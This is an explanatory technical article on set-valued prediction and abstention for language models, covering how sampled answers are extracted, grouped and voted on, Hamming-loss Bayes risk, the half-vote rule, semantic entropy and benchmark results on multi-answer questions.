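# When a language model's sampled answers disagree: set-valued predictions, empty answers and abstention

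## What it means to answer with a set, or with nothing

Set-valued prediction is the practice of answering a question with a set of answers rather than a single one. The set may contain several answers, one, or none, and an empty set usually, but not always, means that the system has declined to answer. The idea developed in work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. It matters for large language models because they can give different answers when asked the same question several times. One can count those answers and work out which set of them would be least bad on average, which is sometimes the empty set.

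### The distribution behind a response

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt the model has a probability distribution over possible responses, called the response distribution. Sampling draws a response at random from this distribution. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours more likely tokens. Greedy decoding instead takes the most likely token at every step, so it produces the same text each time.

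A greedy response or a single sample doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. If 95% of its responses to a question name Paris, the user will probably see "Paris", but the user may well see the same answer if only 35% do and the rest are scattered over a dozen other cities. The greedy response can also differ from what most samples give. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) show a word problem that asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding on Google's PaLM model gave 40 miles because it didn't subtract the last 15. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25 miles, by different reasoning.

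Some questions have more than one right answer. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked "Which oceans border the USA?" three times. Its responses, written as sets, are {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}. The paper's reference answer is {Pacific, Atlantic}, which leaves out the Arctic Ocean, on Alaska's northern coast.

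Each of those bracketed items is an answer set, the set of distinct answers that one response states. The term also refers to the set that the procedure finally returns. A response that names both the Atlantic and the Pacific has two answers in its set. The vote share of an answer is the fraction of sampled responses that contain it, so each ocean here has a vote share of one third. Vote shares can add up to more than one because a single response may name several oceans. Dispersion is how far the response distribution is spread over different answers. Three samples with no overlap suggest high dispersion, but three is very few. Tomov and colleagues drew 20 per question in their experiments.

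### Loss and Bayes risk

Choosing the least bad set requires a loss, which measures how bad one answer set is when another is correct. The Hamming loss counts the answers wrongly included plus the answers wrongly left out. If the correct set is {Pacific, Atlantic}, then {Pacific} has a loss of 1, the empty set 2, and {Indian} 3.

The true answer isn't known when a question comes in, so the procedure uses the response distribution as a stand-in. The Bayes risk of an answer set is its expected loss if the response distribution is treated as the belief about what is true. In practice, this is the set's average loss against the sampled answer sets. {Pacific} has a loss of 0 against the response that agrees with it and 2 against each of the other two, so its Bayes risk is 4/3. The empty set misses one ocean each time, so its Bayes risk is 1. No other set has a lower risk, so the empty set is Bayes-optimal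 even though every response named an ocean.

Calling the empty set optimal assumes that the samples fairly represent the truth, but none of them contained two oceans, as the paper's reference answer does. Against that reference answer, the empty set has a loss of 2, while a response picked at random from the three has an average loss of 5/3. If all three responses had been {Indian}, then {Indian} would have had a Bayes risk of zero despite not matching the reference answer.

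### Two meanings of coverage

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a system that sometimes declines to answer. Coverage is the fraction of questions the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those questions. Each is of little use without the other, since a system can avoid all errors by never answering.

"Coverage" can mean the fraction of questions answered, but it has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a calibration set (questions with known answers) to build answer sets that contain a correct answer at a rate chosen in advance. In that literature, coverage is the rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the word this way, and so does *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026), where returning every answer the model produced gives the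 highest achievable coverage. Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) defines both quantities within about a page of each other. It is safer to keep "coverage" for the fraction of questions answered and to use "containment rate" for how often a returned set contains a correct answer.

A system can have a low selective risk and still have a low containment rate. Suppose it faces 100 questions, returns the empty set for 40 of them, and returns a non-empty set for the other 60, of which 54 contain a correct answer. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 10%, but its containment rate is only 54%, because the conformal definition averages over all questions and an empty set can't contain a correct answer. A system that returns every candidate it can generate for every question has 100% coverage and may have a containment rate close to that, but the user learns almost nothing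 from its sets.

### Four kinds of empty answer

A log that records only a pair of empty brackets leaves open what happened. There are at least four possibilities.

When the true answer is "none", as it is for "Which oceans border Switzerland?", the empty set is the complete and correct answer. Counting it as abstention would be a mistake, because abstaining means not committing to any answer.

The model's own response may be "I don't know". Most work on chatbots calls this abstention, but uses the word loosely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as refusal to answer, then describes a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and responses that present several perspectives without preferring any. Under the grading criteria in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, a model can earn credit for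 abstaining on an ambiguous question by acknowledging the ambiguity and then answering every reading of it, so a set of several answers can count as an abstention. Tomov and colleagues use a second model to extract answers from each response, and instruct it to write "I don't know" when a response names nothing. Unless the software treats that phrase separately, it can count the phrase as an answer when it tallies votes.

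An answer may also be empty because no candidate passed a threshold. In that case, software outside the model withheld the answer, even though the model may have given a definite one every time. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the empty-set symbol when the best answer's confidence score does not exceed a threshold the designer chose. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the prompts contain no confidence thresholds and the surrounding framework records a stock abstention whenever one of its checks rejects a question.

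Finally, the Bayes-optimal set may be empty, as with the oceans. This follows from the loss and the samples, without anyone choosing a confidence threshold. Tomov and colleagues interpret the empty set as abstention, which seems reasonable, but the Hamming loss has no separate option for declining to answer. It doesn't distinguish the empty set in the ocean case from the empty set that correctly answers the question about Switzerland. The empty set is chosen for the oceans because it has the lowest expected loss.

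A model can also decline to answer by returning every class, which commits it to no more than an empty set does. *Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction* (2020) describes the older reject option this way, as a choice between predicting one class and predicting all of them. Rabanser treats an empty set as explicit abstention and an oversized one as implicit abstention.

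### From the reject option to counting repeated answers

The theory of when to decline is about half a century older than this work on language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input, and related its error rate to its rejection rate. (Rabanser traces the rule to a 1957 paper.) In the simplest case, a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and declining has a fixed loss c between 0 and 1. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should decline when 1 − p is greater than c. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when p is at least 0.8. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) gives the rule for any loss function, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and decline if that loss is at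 least the loss from declining. These rules assume that the probabilities are reliable and that someone has set the loss for declining.

Language-model research first adopted the voting half of this idea, without the option to decline. In 2022, the usual method for reasoning problems was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model writes out its steps before answering. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 such responses per question and returned the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it, a method they called self-consistency. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, it raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the response made almost no difference (74.1%), because those probabilities were all close together.

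In Chow's terms, the most frequent answer has the lowest expected loss when every error is equally bad. Self-consistency always returns that answer, whether 39 of 40 samples agree on it or only 6. But Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with it correlated closely with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

Cole and colleagues turned that suggestion into a rule for abstaining. They took PaLM's greedy answer to a factual question and sampled ten more answers at a fairly low temperature. Their confidence score was the fraction of samples that matched the greedy answer, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, even if another answer was more common. The system abstains when the score is below a threshold. They compared this score mainly with likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the text of its answer.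 For each measure, they calculated the percentage of questions the system could answer, taking the most confident first, while staying at least 80% accurate. They ran the test on PaLM and on Flan-PaLM, a version trained further to follow instructions.

| Model and questions | Likelihood | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, unambiguous questions | 44.2 | 45.4 |
| PaLM, ambiguous questions | 17.4 | 26.2 |
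| Flan-PaLM, unambiguous questions | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Flan-PaLM, ambiguous questions | 27.3 | 52.9 |

Counting hardly helped on clear questions. It helped on questions with more than one reasonable reading, such as "Where does the new Fallout game take place?", and the gain was largest for the instruction-tuned model. Part of the reason is that likelihood scores a single string of words, whereas counting adds up all the wordings of the same answer. Two simpler methods did poorly. Having the model check its own answer reduced coverage on the clear questions to 9.0%, and giving it the option of responding "unknown" was not effective either.

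In the figures for ambiguous questions, an answer counts as correct if it fits any reading of the question. When Cole and colleagues accepted only answers that fit the reading PaLM had stated, repetition still scored higher on the same questions (20.6 against 12.4), but it scored slightly lower on a separate set whose answers depend on the date (2.4 against 3.0). These results come from one family of models, now several generations old. The study's best method for identifying ambiguous questions classified only 58% of questions correctly, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. A low count shows that the answers vary, but not whether they vary because the model doesn't know the fact or because the question is missing a detail.

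Later work reintroduced expected loss. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) scores generated text by its expected utility, the negative of expected loss, and abstains when that utility is low. Tomov and colleagues apply the same decision theory to answer sets, so the output can be a combination of answers that no single response contained, or nothing.

Put together, the procedure runs as follows:

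1. Sample several responses to the same question and reduce each one to an answer set.
2. Compute the vote shares and, from them, the set with the lowest Bayes risk.
3. Check that the loss behind that computation matches what errors and omissions cost in the task at hand.
4. Draw enough samples that the result does not hang on one or two votes.
5. Use a calibration set to choose a threshold for declining.
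6. Return a single answer, a set, or an explanation of why there is none.
7. Measure coverage and selective risk on new questions.

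## Reducing free-text responses to answers that can be counted

A program that compares responses as raw text treats "Paris", "It's Paris." and "The capital is Paris" as three different answers. Before counting votes, the program therefore has to reduce each response to a set of short answers and merge different wordings of the same answer into a single candidate. Mistakes at this stage can produce an empty answer even when the model gave the same answer nearly every time.

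### From a response to a row of zeros and ones

Tomov and colleagues use a second language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, for the first part of this job. Given the question and one response, it lists the answers in that response, one per line. They instruct it to list only what the response explicitly states, split lists such as "A, B and C" into separate items, merge synonyms under one wording, drop articles and hedges, and ignore explanations. The restriction to explicit statements is important because gpt-4.1-mini could probably name the oceans that border the USA without reading the response. If it corrected responses while extracting from them, the votes would partly reflect its own answers.

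The answers extracted from all the responses then go into one list of candidates. Each response becomes a row in a table with one column per candidate, and each cell is 1 if the response gave that answer and 0 if it didn't. The average of a column is that candidate's vote share. The list holds only answers that some response stated. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) points out that no choice among sampled answers can recover a correct one that the model never produced.

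Here are six invented responses to the question "Which chemical elements are liquid at room temperature?" The correct answer is mercury and bromine.

| Response | Extracted items | Mercury | Bromine | Gallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mercury and bromine." | mercury, bromine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Quicksilver and bromine." | quicksilver, bromine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Br and mercury." | Br, mercury | 1 | 1 | 0 |
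| "Hg. Gallium comes close, but it melts at about 30 °C." | Hg | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know." | I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Hg, Br and possibly gallium." | Hg, Br, gallium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Vote share** | | **5/6** | **4/6** | **1/6** |

The fourth response mentions gallium only to rule it out, so it doesn't count as a vote for gallium. The sixth offers gallium with a hedge, which is lost in the count. Under the Hamming loss, the best set contains every answer with a vote share of at least one half, so the procedure returns {mercury, bromine}.

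That result depends on counting "Hg" and "quicksilver" as mercury and "Br" as bromine. If the program counts the extracted items as written, "mercury", "Hg", "bromine" and "Br" get two votes each, and "quicksilver" and "gallium" get one each. No item reaches three votes out of six, so the procedure returns the empty set.

### Matching different wordings

The extraction prompt handles one response at a time, so it can merge synonyms only within that response. It might produce "Atlantic Ocean" from one response and "Atlantic" from the next. Tomov and colleagues don't describe how they match wordings across responses when a question has several answers. When a question has a single answer, they group the responses using DeBERTa, a language model, to judge entailment.

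One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts count as the same answer only if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in France" are different answers because the first entails the second, but the second doesn't entail the first. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses this test to group answers one at a time. An answer joins an existing group if it and the group's representative entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group.

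*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) takes a simpler approach, with fixed rules for each type of answer. For short text, the rules ignore capitalization, punctuation and articles, and then require an exact match. For numbers, they ignore units and thousands separators, and require agreement within a tiny tolerance. These rules are predictable and take little compute, but they would never match "Hg" to "mercury" without a list of aliases.

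Other methods turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Azizi takes the first ungrouped response, adds every other ungrouped response whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, and repeats until none are left. The most frequent response in each group becomes its label. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, instead choose the number of groups by checking how compact and well separated the groups are. A real response represents each group, so a person can inspect the grouping. But their method tries at least two groups unless the embeddings are practically identical, so it would normally split ten differently worded responses that all mean Paris.

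### False splits and false merges

Suppose 7 of 20 responses give "NYC" (35%), 6 give "New York City" (30%), and the other 7 name various other cities. If the two names stay separate, neither reaches half and the user gets an empty answer. Merging them gives New York City 65% of the vote, so the procedure returns it. The empty answer is a mistake because 13 of the 20 responses name the same city, written in two ways.

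Different names for the same answer have to be merged in each row, before averaging. A response that says "New York City (NYC)" contains one answer and should count once, but adding the vote shares for "New York City" and "NYC" could count it twice.

The opposite mistake, merging different answers, hides disagreement. Suppose 8 of 20 responses name the Republic of the Congo, 7 name the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and 5 name other countries. Neither Congo reaches half of the responses, so the set should be empty. If the software treats the two as one country, their combined share is 75%, and the procedure returns the merged answer with apparent confidence under the more frequent name.

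False splits mostly reduce coverage, because the system declines questions it could have answered. False merges mostly raise selective risk, because the system answers questions it should have declined. False splits are easier to find afterwards because the log contains similar candidates whose combined share would pass the threshold, and a second model can review just those cases. A false merge can be detected from the log only if the system keeps the original wordings along with the merged counts.

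### Responses that don't fit the table

The extractor writes "I don't know" for a response that names nothing, and what the software does with that line can decide the result. Suppose 11 of 20 responses to "What is the capital of Australia?" are "I don't know" and 9 are Canberra:

| Treatment of "I don't know" | Vote shares | Returned set |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a candidate | "I don't know" 55%, Canberra 45% | {"I don't know"} |
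| Encode it as a row of zeros | Canberra 45% | empty |
| Drop the response | Canberra 100% | {Canberra} |

Dropping the "I don't know" responses seems the worst choice, because it makes a model that usually declined look unanimous. Counting "I don't know" as a candidate answer gives a sensible output here, but it also allows odd sets such as {Canberra, "I don't know"} if some responses contain both. A row of zeros avoids this, but it is also the right encoding for the answer "None" to the question about oceans bordering Switzerland. The prompt has no separate rule for "none", so the extractor might rewrite that correct answer as "I don't know". It is safer to use a row of zeros with a label that records why the row is empty.

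The same label can mark refusals. "I can't give medical advice" names no answer, so the prompt's rule would probably turn it into "I don't know", even though the model may have declined because of a policy rather than a lack of knowledge. Systems that group whole responses without extracting answers have a different problem with refusals, which tend to be long and varied. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped responses to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy. The most common error was to put wordy refusals in separate groups.

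The encoding can't represent the doubt in a hedged list. "Probably Sydney, or maybe Melbourne" becomes {Sydney, Melbourne}, which means that both are right. If all 20 responses said this, both cities would have a vote share of 100% and the returned set would have a Bayes risk of zero, even though every response expressed doubt. Tomov and colleagues also test a format that could preserve the doubt, in which the model states a probability for each answer and the software adds up the probabilities of synonyms.

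Some responses can't be parsed. Tomov and colleagues discard them and report that they were extremely rare with the instruction-tuned models they used. Discarding is harmless at that rate, but at higher rates it inflates the shares of the remaining answers, just as dropping "I don't know" does. An answer with 8 votes out of 20 has a 40% share, but if 6 of the other responses are discarded, its share rises to 8 out of 14, or 57%. Chejarla first asks the model to restate an unparseable answer, which left 0.18% of the main answers unusable. If any response to a question is still invalid, Chejarla never acts automatically on that question.

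Answers at different levels of detail are harder, because "the same answer" stops being a consistent relation. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey, notes that grouping methods assume equivalence is symmetric and transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Dates break this assumption. Under Chejarla's rule for dates, a missing month or day matches anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. If "2000" comes first, it becomes the representative and all three responses form one group. If 1 January comes first and 2 February second, "2000" joins the January group, which then wins by two votes to one. Reverse those two and February wins. (Chejarla specified this rule but had no date questions to test it on.)

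Two-way entailment treats the year and the full date as different answers, because the date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the date. This is consistent, but it splits the vote when the question only asks for the year. The simplest fix is to decide how much detail the question needs and tell the extractor to return only that much.

### Semantic entropy

Once responses are in groups, there is another way to score how much they disagree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and it has become a standard comparison for newer methods. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it in three steps: sample responses, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups,

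H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of each group and the sum runs over all groups. The original version weights each response by the probability the model assigned to it. The discrete version simply counts responses, so it works with models whose providers don't reveal probabilities.

With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy of ten responses is 0 if they all fall in one group, 0.69 if they split evenly between two groups, and 2.30 if each is in a group of its own. A high value suggests that the system's answer should not be trusted. Semantic entropy doesn't determine which answer to return, so the system has to choose one separately.

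Entropy also depends on how the minority responses are spread across answers, which does not affect Bayes risk if only exact matches count as correct. Suppose one question has vote shares of 60% and 40%, and another has 60% and four answers at 10% each. The best answer has a Bayes risk of 0.4 in both cases, because 40% of the responses disagree with it, but the entropies are 0.67 and 1.23.

The difference is larger when responses contain several answers. "Atlantic and Pacific" entails "Pacific" but not the reverse, so semantic entropy puts them in separate groups and treats them as no closer than "Atlantic and Pacific" and "Indian". The Hamming loss is lower when answers overlap. Tomov and colleagues compared how well Bayes risk and semantic entropy ranked answers by quality, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with several answers, Bayes risk scored between 0.75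 and 0.81 across four models, and semantic entropy between 0.72 and 0.77. On TriviaQA, whose trivia questions have single answers, the scores differed by at most about 0.02.

### How much grouping errors matter

In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), grouping responses without first extracting their answers produced maximum entropy on the question about Australia's capital, even though the responses agreed almost unanimously on the city. Several correctly named Canberra but added invented details, such as the wrong region or made-up statistics. A short answer doesn't entail those extra claims, so the entailment model put the responses in different groups. Extracting a short answer before grouping fixed this.

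Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured this kind of error on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as a three-word reply and a full sentence that both named Paris, so they are likely to split answers that belong together. General-purpose embeddings are likely to make the opposite error and merge answers that should be separate. They gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other was identical except for a changed key fact.

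They then trained an encoder as their own comparison model. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, had another model mark each one right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place two right answers to a question close together and a right and a wrong one far apart. They put the encoder into existing methods, changed nothing else, and tested the methods on 18 combinations of models and datasets, including questions about images. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The average AUROC for semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.577, not much better than chance, to 0.840.

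Chejarla's results suggest a much smaller effect. On two sets of short-answer questions, replacing exact matching with an entailment model lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points for every method based on agreement. In a check of 200 of the entailment model's merges, 8% were clearly wrong. Chejarla used one small entailment model and doesn't claim the result holds for others.

These findings are compatible if the form of the responses matters most. Chejarla compared a short answer field, whereas Hoche and colleagues' examples are mostly full sentences, which contain more irrelevant wording that can cause errors. Tomov and colleagues told their models to give only the answer on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy with an entailment model scored between 0.71 and 0.78. The models and sampling settings also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Short answers don't remove the problem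 entirely, since the review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that missed entailments inflated entropy particularly on TriviaQA's short answers.

Including the question when comparing answers can resolve ambiguity, since "London" on its own could be a city or an author's surname. Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder with the question included, and it did worse in all 18 combinations when they retrained it without the question. But in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, adding the question to the input of a general entailment model, whose training data didn't have this format, made it miss matches between nearly identical answers.

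Average accuracy can also hide how much one mistake matters. If 18 of 20 samples give the same answer, that answer stays in the set even after losing two votes to a variant spelling, but an answer with 11 votes would fall to 9, or 45%, and drop out. Grouping errors therefore do the most damage on questions where the vote is close, so the groups for those questions should be checked by hand.

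## Computing the best set, and why it can be empty

Once every response is a row of zeros and ones, the program has to find the answer set with the lowest Bayes risk. Each additional candidate doubles the number of possible sets, so 20 candidates allow more than a million. Under the Hamming loss, the program doesn't need to compare these sets, because it can decide whether to include each candidate using only that candidate's vote share.

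### Deriving the half-vote rule

The Hamming loss is the number of mistakes in a set, with at most one mistake per candidate. The expected loss is therefore the sum of the probabilities of a mistake on each candidate.

Take a candidate with vote share p. If the returned set includes it, the set disagrees with every response that left it out, which is a fraction 1 − p of them. If the set omits it, the set disagrees with the fraction p that included it. Adding up the candidates gives

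Bayes risk = (sum of 1 − p over the answers in the set) + (sum of p over the answers left out).

Each candidate has its own term, so the program can minimize each term separately. Including an answer adds 1 − p to the risk and omitting it adds p, so including it is at least as good when p is at least one half. The half-vote rule returns every answer whose vote share is at least one half. The lowest risk is the sum of min(p, 1 − p) over the candidates. Each term is at most one half, so with K candidates the lowest risk is at most K/2.

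It doesn't matter whether answers tend to occur together, as the Atlantic and the Pacific do, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values either way. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) makes this point about programs that attach several labels to one input. It also notes that a loss that gives credit only for an exact match requires finding the most probable whole set, and vote shares are not enough for that.

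The threshold is one half because the Hamming loss weights wrong inclusions and omissions equally. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) shows that the threshold moves when the weights differ.

### Two worked examples

In the ocean example, the three responses were {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}, so each ocean has a vote share of one third. Including an ocean costs 2/3 and omitting it costs 1/3:

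| Returned set | Expected wrong inclusions | Expected omissions | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one ocean | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Any two oceans | 4/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| All three | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each ocean added to the set raises the risk by 1/3, so the best choice is to add none.

Now suppose that 20 responses to the same question are {Pacific, Atlantic} 12 times, {Pacific} 5 times and {Indian} 3 times.

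| Candidate | Vote share | Cost of including | Cost of omitting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | include |
| Atlantic | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | include |
| Indian | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 | omit |

The rule returns {Pacific, Atlantic}, with a risk of 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.7. Comparing the set with the responses directly gives the same figure. The set makes no mistakes against the 12 identical responses, one against each of the 5 that name only the Pacific, and three against each of the 3 that name only the Indian Ocean, which is 14 mistakes over 20 responses. Returning {Pacific} alone would have a risk of 0.9, and returning nothing would have a risk of 1.6.

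The best set can also be a combination that no response contained. If three responses are {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Pacific, Arctic} and {Atlantic, Arctic}, each ocean has a vote share of two thirds and the rule returns all three, which is the full correct answer. Its risk is 1, while each of the actual responses has a risk of 4/3. Tomov and colleagues see this as the main advantage of working with sets instead of text. Counting votes also takes only a single pass, whereas choosing one of 20 sampled texts requires comparing up to 190 pairs and can't do better than the best text in the sample.

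### When each response has one answer

Many questions call for a single answer, so each response names just one. The vote shares add up to 1, so at most one answer can have more than half of the votes. If no answer reaches half, the rule returns nothing.

This is Chow's reject rule with the loss for declining set to half the loss for an error. When the correct set has one member, the correct answer has a Hamming loss of 0, the empty set has a loss of 1, and a wrong answer has a loss of 2, because it includes something false and also omits the truth. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) derives the same result for ordinary classifiers. With these losses, the best classifier names a class only if that class has more than half the probability. Choosing the Hamming loss therefore sets a confidence threshold of 50%, even though nobody has to choose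 one directly.

Self-consistency has no such threshold. If the most common answer has 19 of 40 votes, self-consistency still returns it, whereas the half-vote rule returns nothing. Which is better depends on how bad an error is compared with no answer.

The table shows what happens to 20 responses as the votes spread out. The last column is the entropy of the vote shares, computed with natural logarithms.

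| Votes | Returned set | Bayes risk | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for A | {A} | 0 | 0 |
| 11 for A, 9 for B | {A} | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 10 for A, 10 for B | {A, B} | 1 | 0.69 |
| 9 for A, 9 for B, 2 for C | empty | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 each for 20 answers | empty | 1 | 3.00 |

With the 10–10 split, {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty set all have a risk of exactly 1, so any of them is Bayes-optimal. Tomov and colleagues include an answer whose share is exactly one half, which gives {A, B}. *Reliable Multi-label Classification* (2019) uses the same formula for expected loss but leaves out an answer at exactly one half, which gives the empty set. A user could see two answers or none depending on whether a programmer wrote "at least" or "more than". If the question has only one correct answer, {A, B} must contain a wrong one, and under the Hamming loss it is no better than the empty set even when A or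 B is correct.

In the 9–9–2 split, the rule returns the empty set, though the differences in risk are small: 1 for the empty set, 1.1 for {A} and 1.2 for {A, B}. The two votes for C are enough to remove both A and B because they leave each with 45% of the vote, and the rule applies to each answer separately, even though 90% of the responses chose one or the other. With only 20 samples, another draw from the same model could easily give a different result.

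### The risk of an empty set

The empty set omits every candidate, so its risk is the sum of all the vote shares, which equals the average number of answers per response. If every response contains one answer, this risk is 1, no matter how widely the answers are spread.

The Bayes risk therefore saturates at 1. With one answer per response, it is 2(1 − p) when the most common answer has a share p of at least one half, and 1 when the share is lower. A 9–9–2 split and 20 different answers both have a risk of 1, although in the first case 18 of the 20 responses give one of two answers, and in the second the responses look like guesses. Entropy distinguishes the two cases clearly, at 0.95 for the first and 3.00 for the second.

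Saturation does not change the returned set, which is empty in both cases. It matters if someone later ranks the declined questions by risk, for example to decide which ones a person should review first. The log should therefore include the largest vote share or the entropy alongside the risk.

If responses contain several answers, the risk of an empty set can exceed 1. Suppose a model names five band members in each response, and no name reaches half of the votes. The risk is 5. If the model is asked about the band's founder and gives one name per response, again with no majority, the risk is 1. The risk is five times as high for the members because the lists are five times as long, so the difference doesn't show that the model is less sure about the members than about the founder.

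Low risk values are more informative. If all the responses to "Which oceans border Switzerland?" are "none", the empty set has a risk of 0. In the example where 9 of 20 responses name Canberra and the other 11 are "I don't know", its risk is 0.45. So the risk shows whether the responses were mostly empty or named conflicting answers, which can't be seen from the empty set alone.

### What a high or low risk implies about the truth

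The Bayes risk is the lowest average loss that any possible answer set can have against the model's responses. If the question has one correct answer set, that set's average loss can't be lower than this minimum. A high Bayes risk therefore implies that the responses are, on average, far from the truth, and Tomov and colleagues use it as a lower bound on that distance.

For the US oceans example, the Bayes risk is 1, so the responses average at least one mistake each, whatever the correct set is. They average 5/3 mistakes against the reference answer {Pacific, Atlantic}.

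The bound applies to the sampled responses, and the returned set may be more accurate than they are. If the responses are {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Pacific, Arctic} and {Atlantic, Arctic}, the Bayes risk is 1 and each response leaves out one ocean, but the returned set, {Pacific, Atlantic, Arctic}, is completely correct.

A low Bayes risk doesn't guarantee a low error, because a lower bound of 0 is compatible with any amount of error. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be "confidently wrong", as it would be if every response were {Indian}. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because the model would probably keep giving the same wrong answer.

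The argument also assumes there is only one correct set. When a question has two reasonable readings, the risk can be high even though every response is correct under one of them.

### Results on questions with several answers

To test the rule, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with more than one correct answer. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) had collected 2,042 of them in *MAQA*, covering world knowledge, mathematics and commonsense reasoning. One asks who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, and its correct answers are Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden. The world-knowledge questions adapted from an existing dataset average 4.5 answers. Another 50 questions with long lists of answers, such as the members of the Commonwealth, average about 33. Yang and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, so all the answers to a question are correct under the same reading.

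Tomov and colleagues drew 20 responses per question from each of four small or medium-sized models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They later added the larger Qwen-2.5-72B. They compared the Bayes-optimal set with several ordinary ways of producing a response. One was beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete text it finds. Another was choosing the sampled response with the lowest Bayes risk.

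They divided the Hamming loss by the number of correct answers so that questions with long and short lists would be comparable. They also measured F1, which combines the fraction of returned answers that are correct with the fraction of correct answers that are returned. A lower normalised loss and a higher F1 are better.

| Model | Loss, beam search | Loss, lowest-risk response | Loss, Bayes-optimal set | F1, beam search | F1, Bayes-optimal set |
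|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.892 | 0.838 | 0.729 | 0.548 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.601 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.953 | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.695 | 0.698 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.554 | 0.495 | 0.477 | 0.748 | 0.755 |

The Bayes-optimal set had the lowest loss for every model, between 10% and 18% below beam search. The F1 gains were much smaller. No model except Gemma-3-4B gained more than 0.007 over beam search, and Gemma-3-12B gained nothing.

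The improvement in Hamming loss was largest on questions where the distribution over answer sets had high entropy. When entropy is low, the responses are nearly identical, so every method returns much the same set. At high entropy, beam search returns one of many improbable responses, while the Bayes-optimal set contains only the answers that appear in at least half of the responses. Tomov and colleagues conclude that their method helps most when the model is uncertain, but the rule is also most likely to return an empty set on these questions.

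### How much of the gain could come from declining

Every MAQA question has at least two correct answers, so the empty set is never correct. Its normalised loss is exactly 1, because it omits all the correct answers and includes no wrong ones. For the question about the judges, the loss is 2/3 for Cowell alone, 1 for Cowell plus one wrong name, and 4/3 for one wrong name alone. In general, a response has a lower loss than the empty set only if it contains more correct answers than wrong ones.

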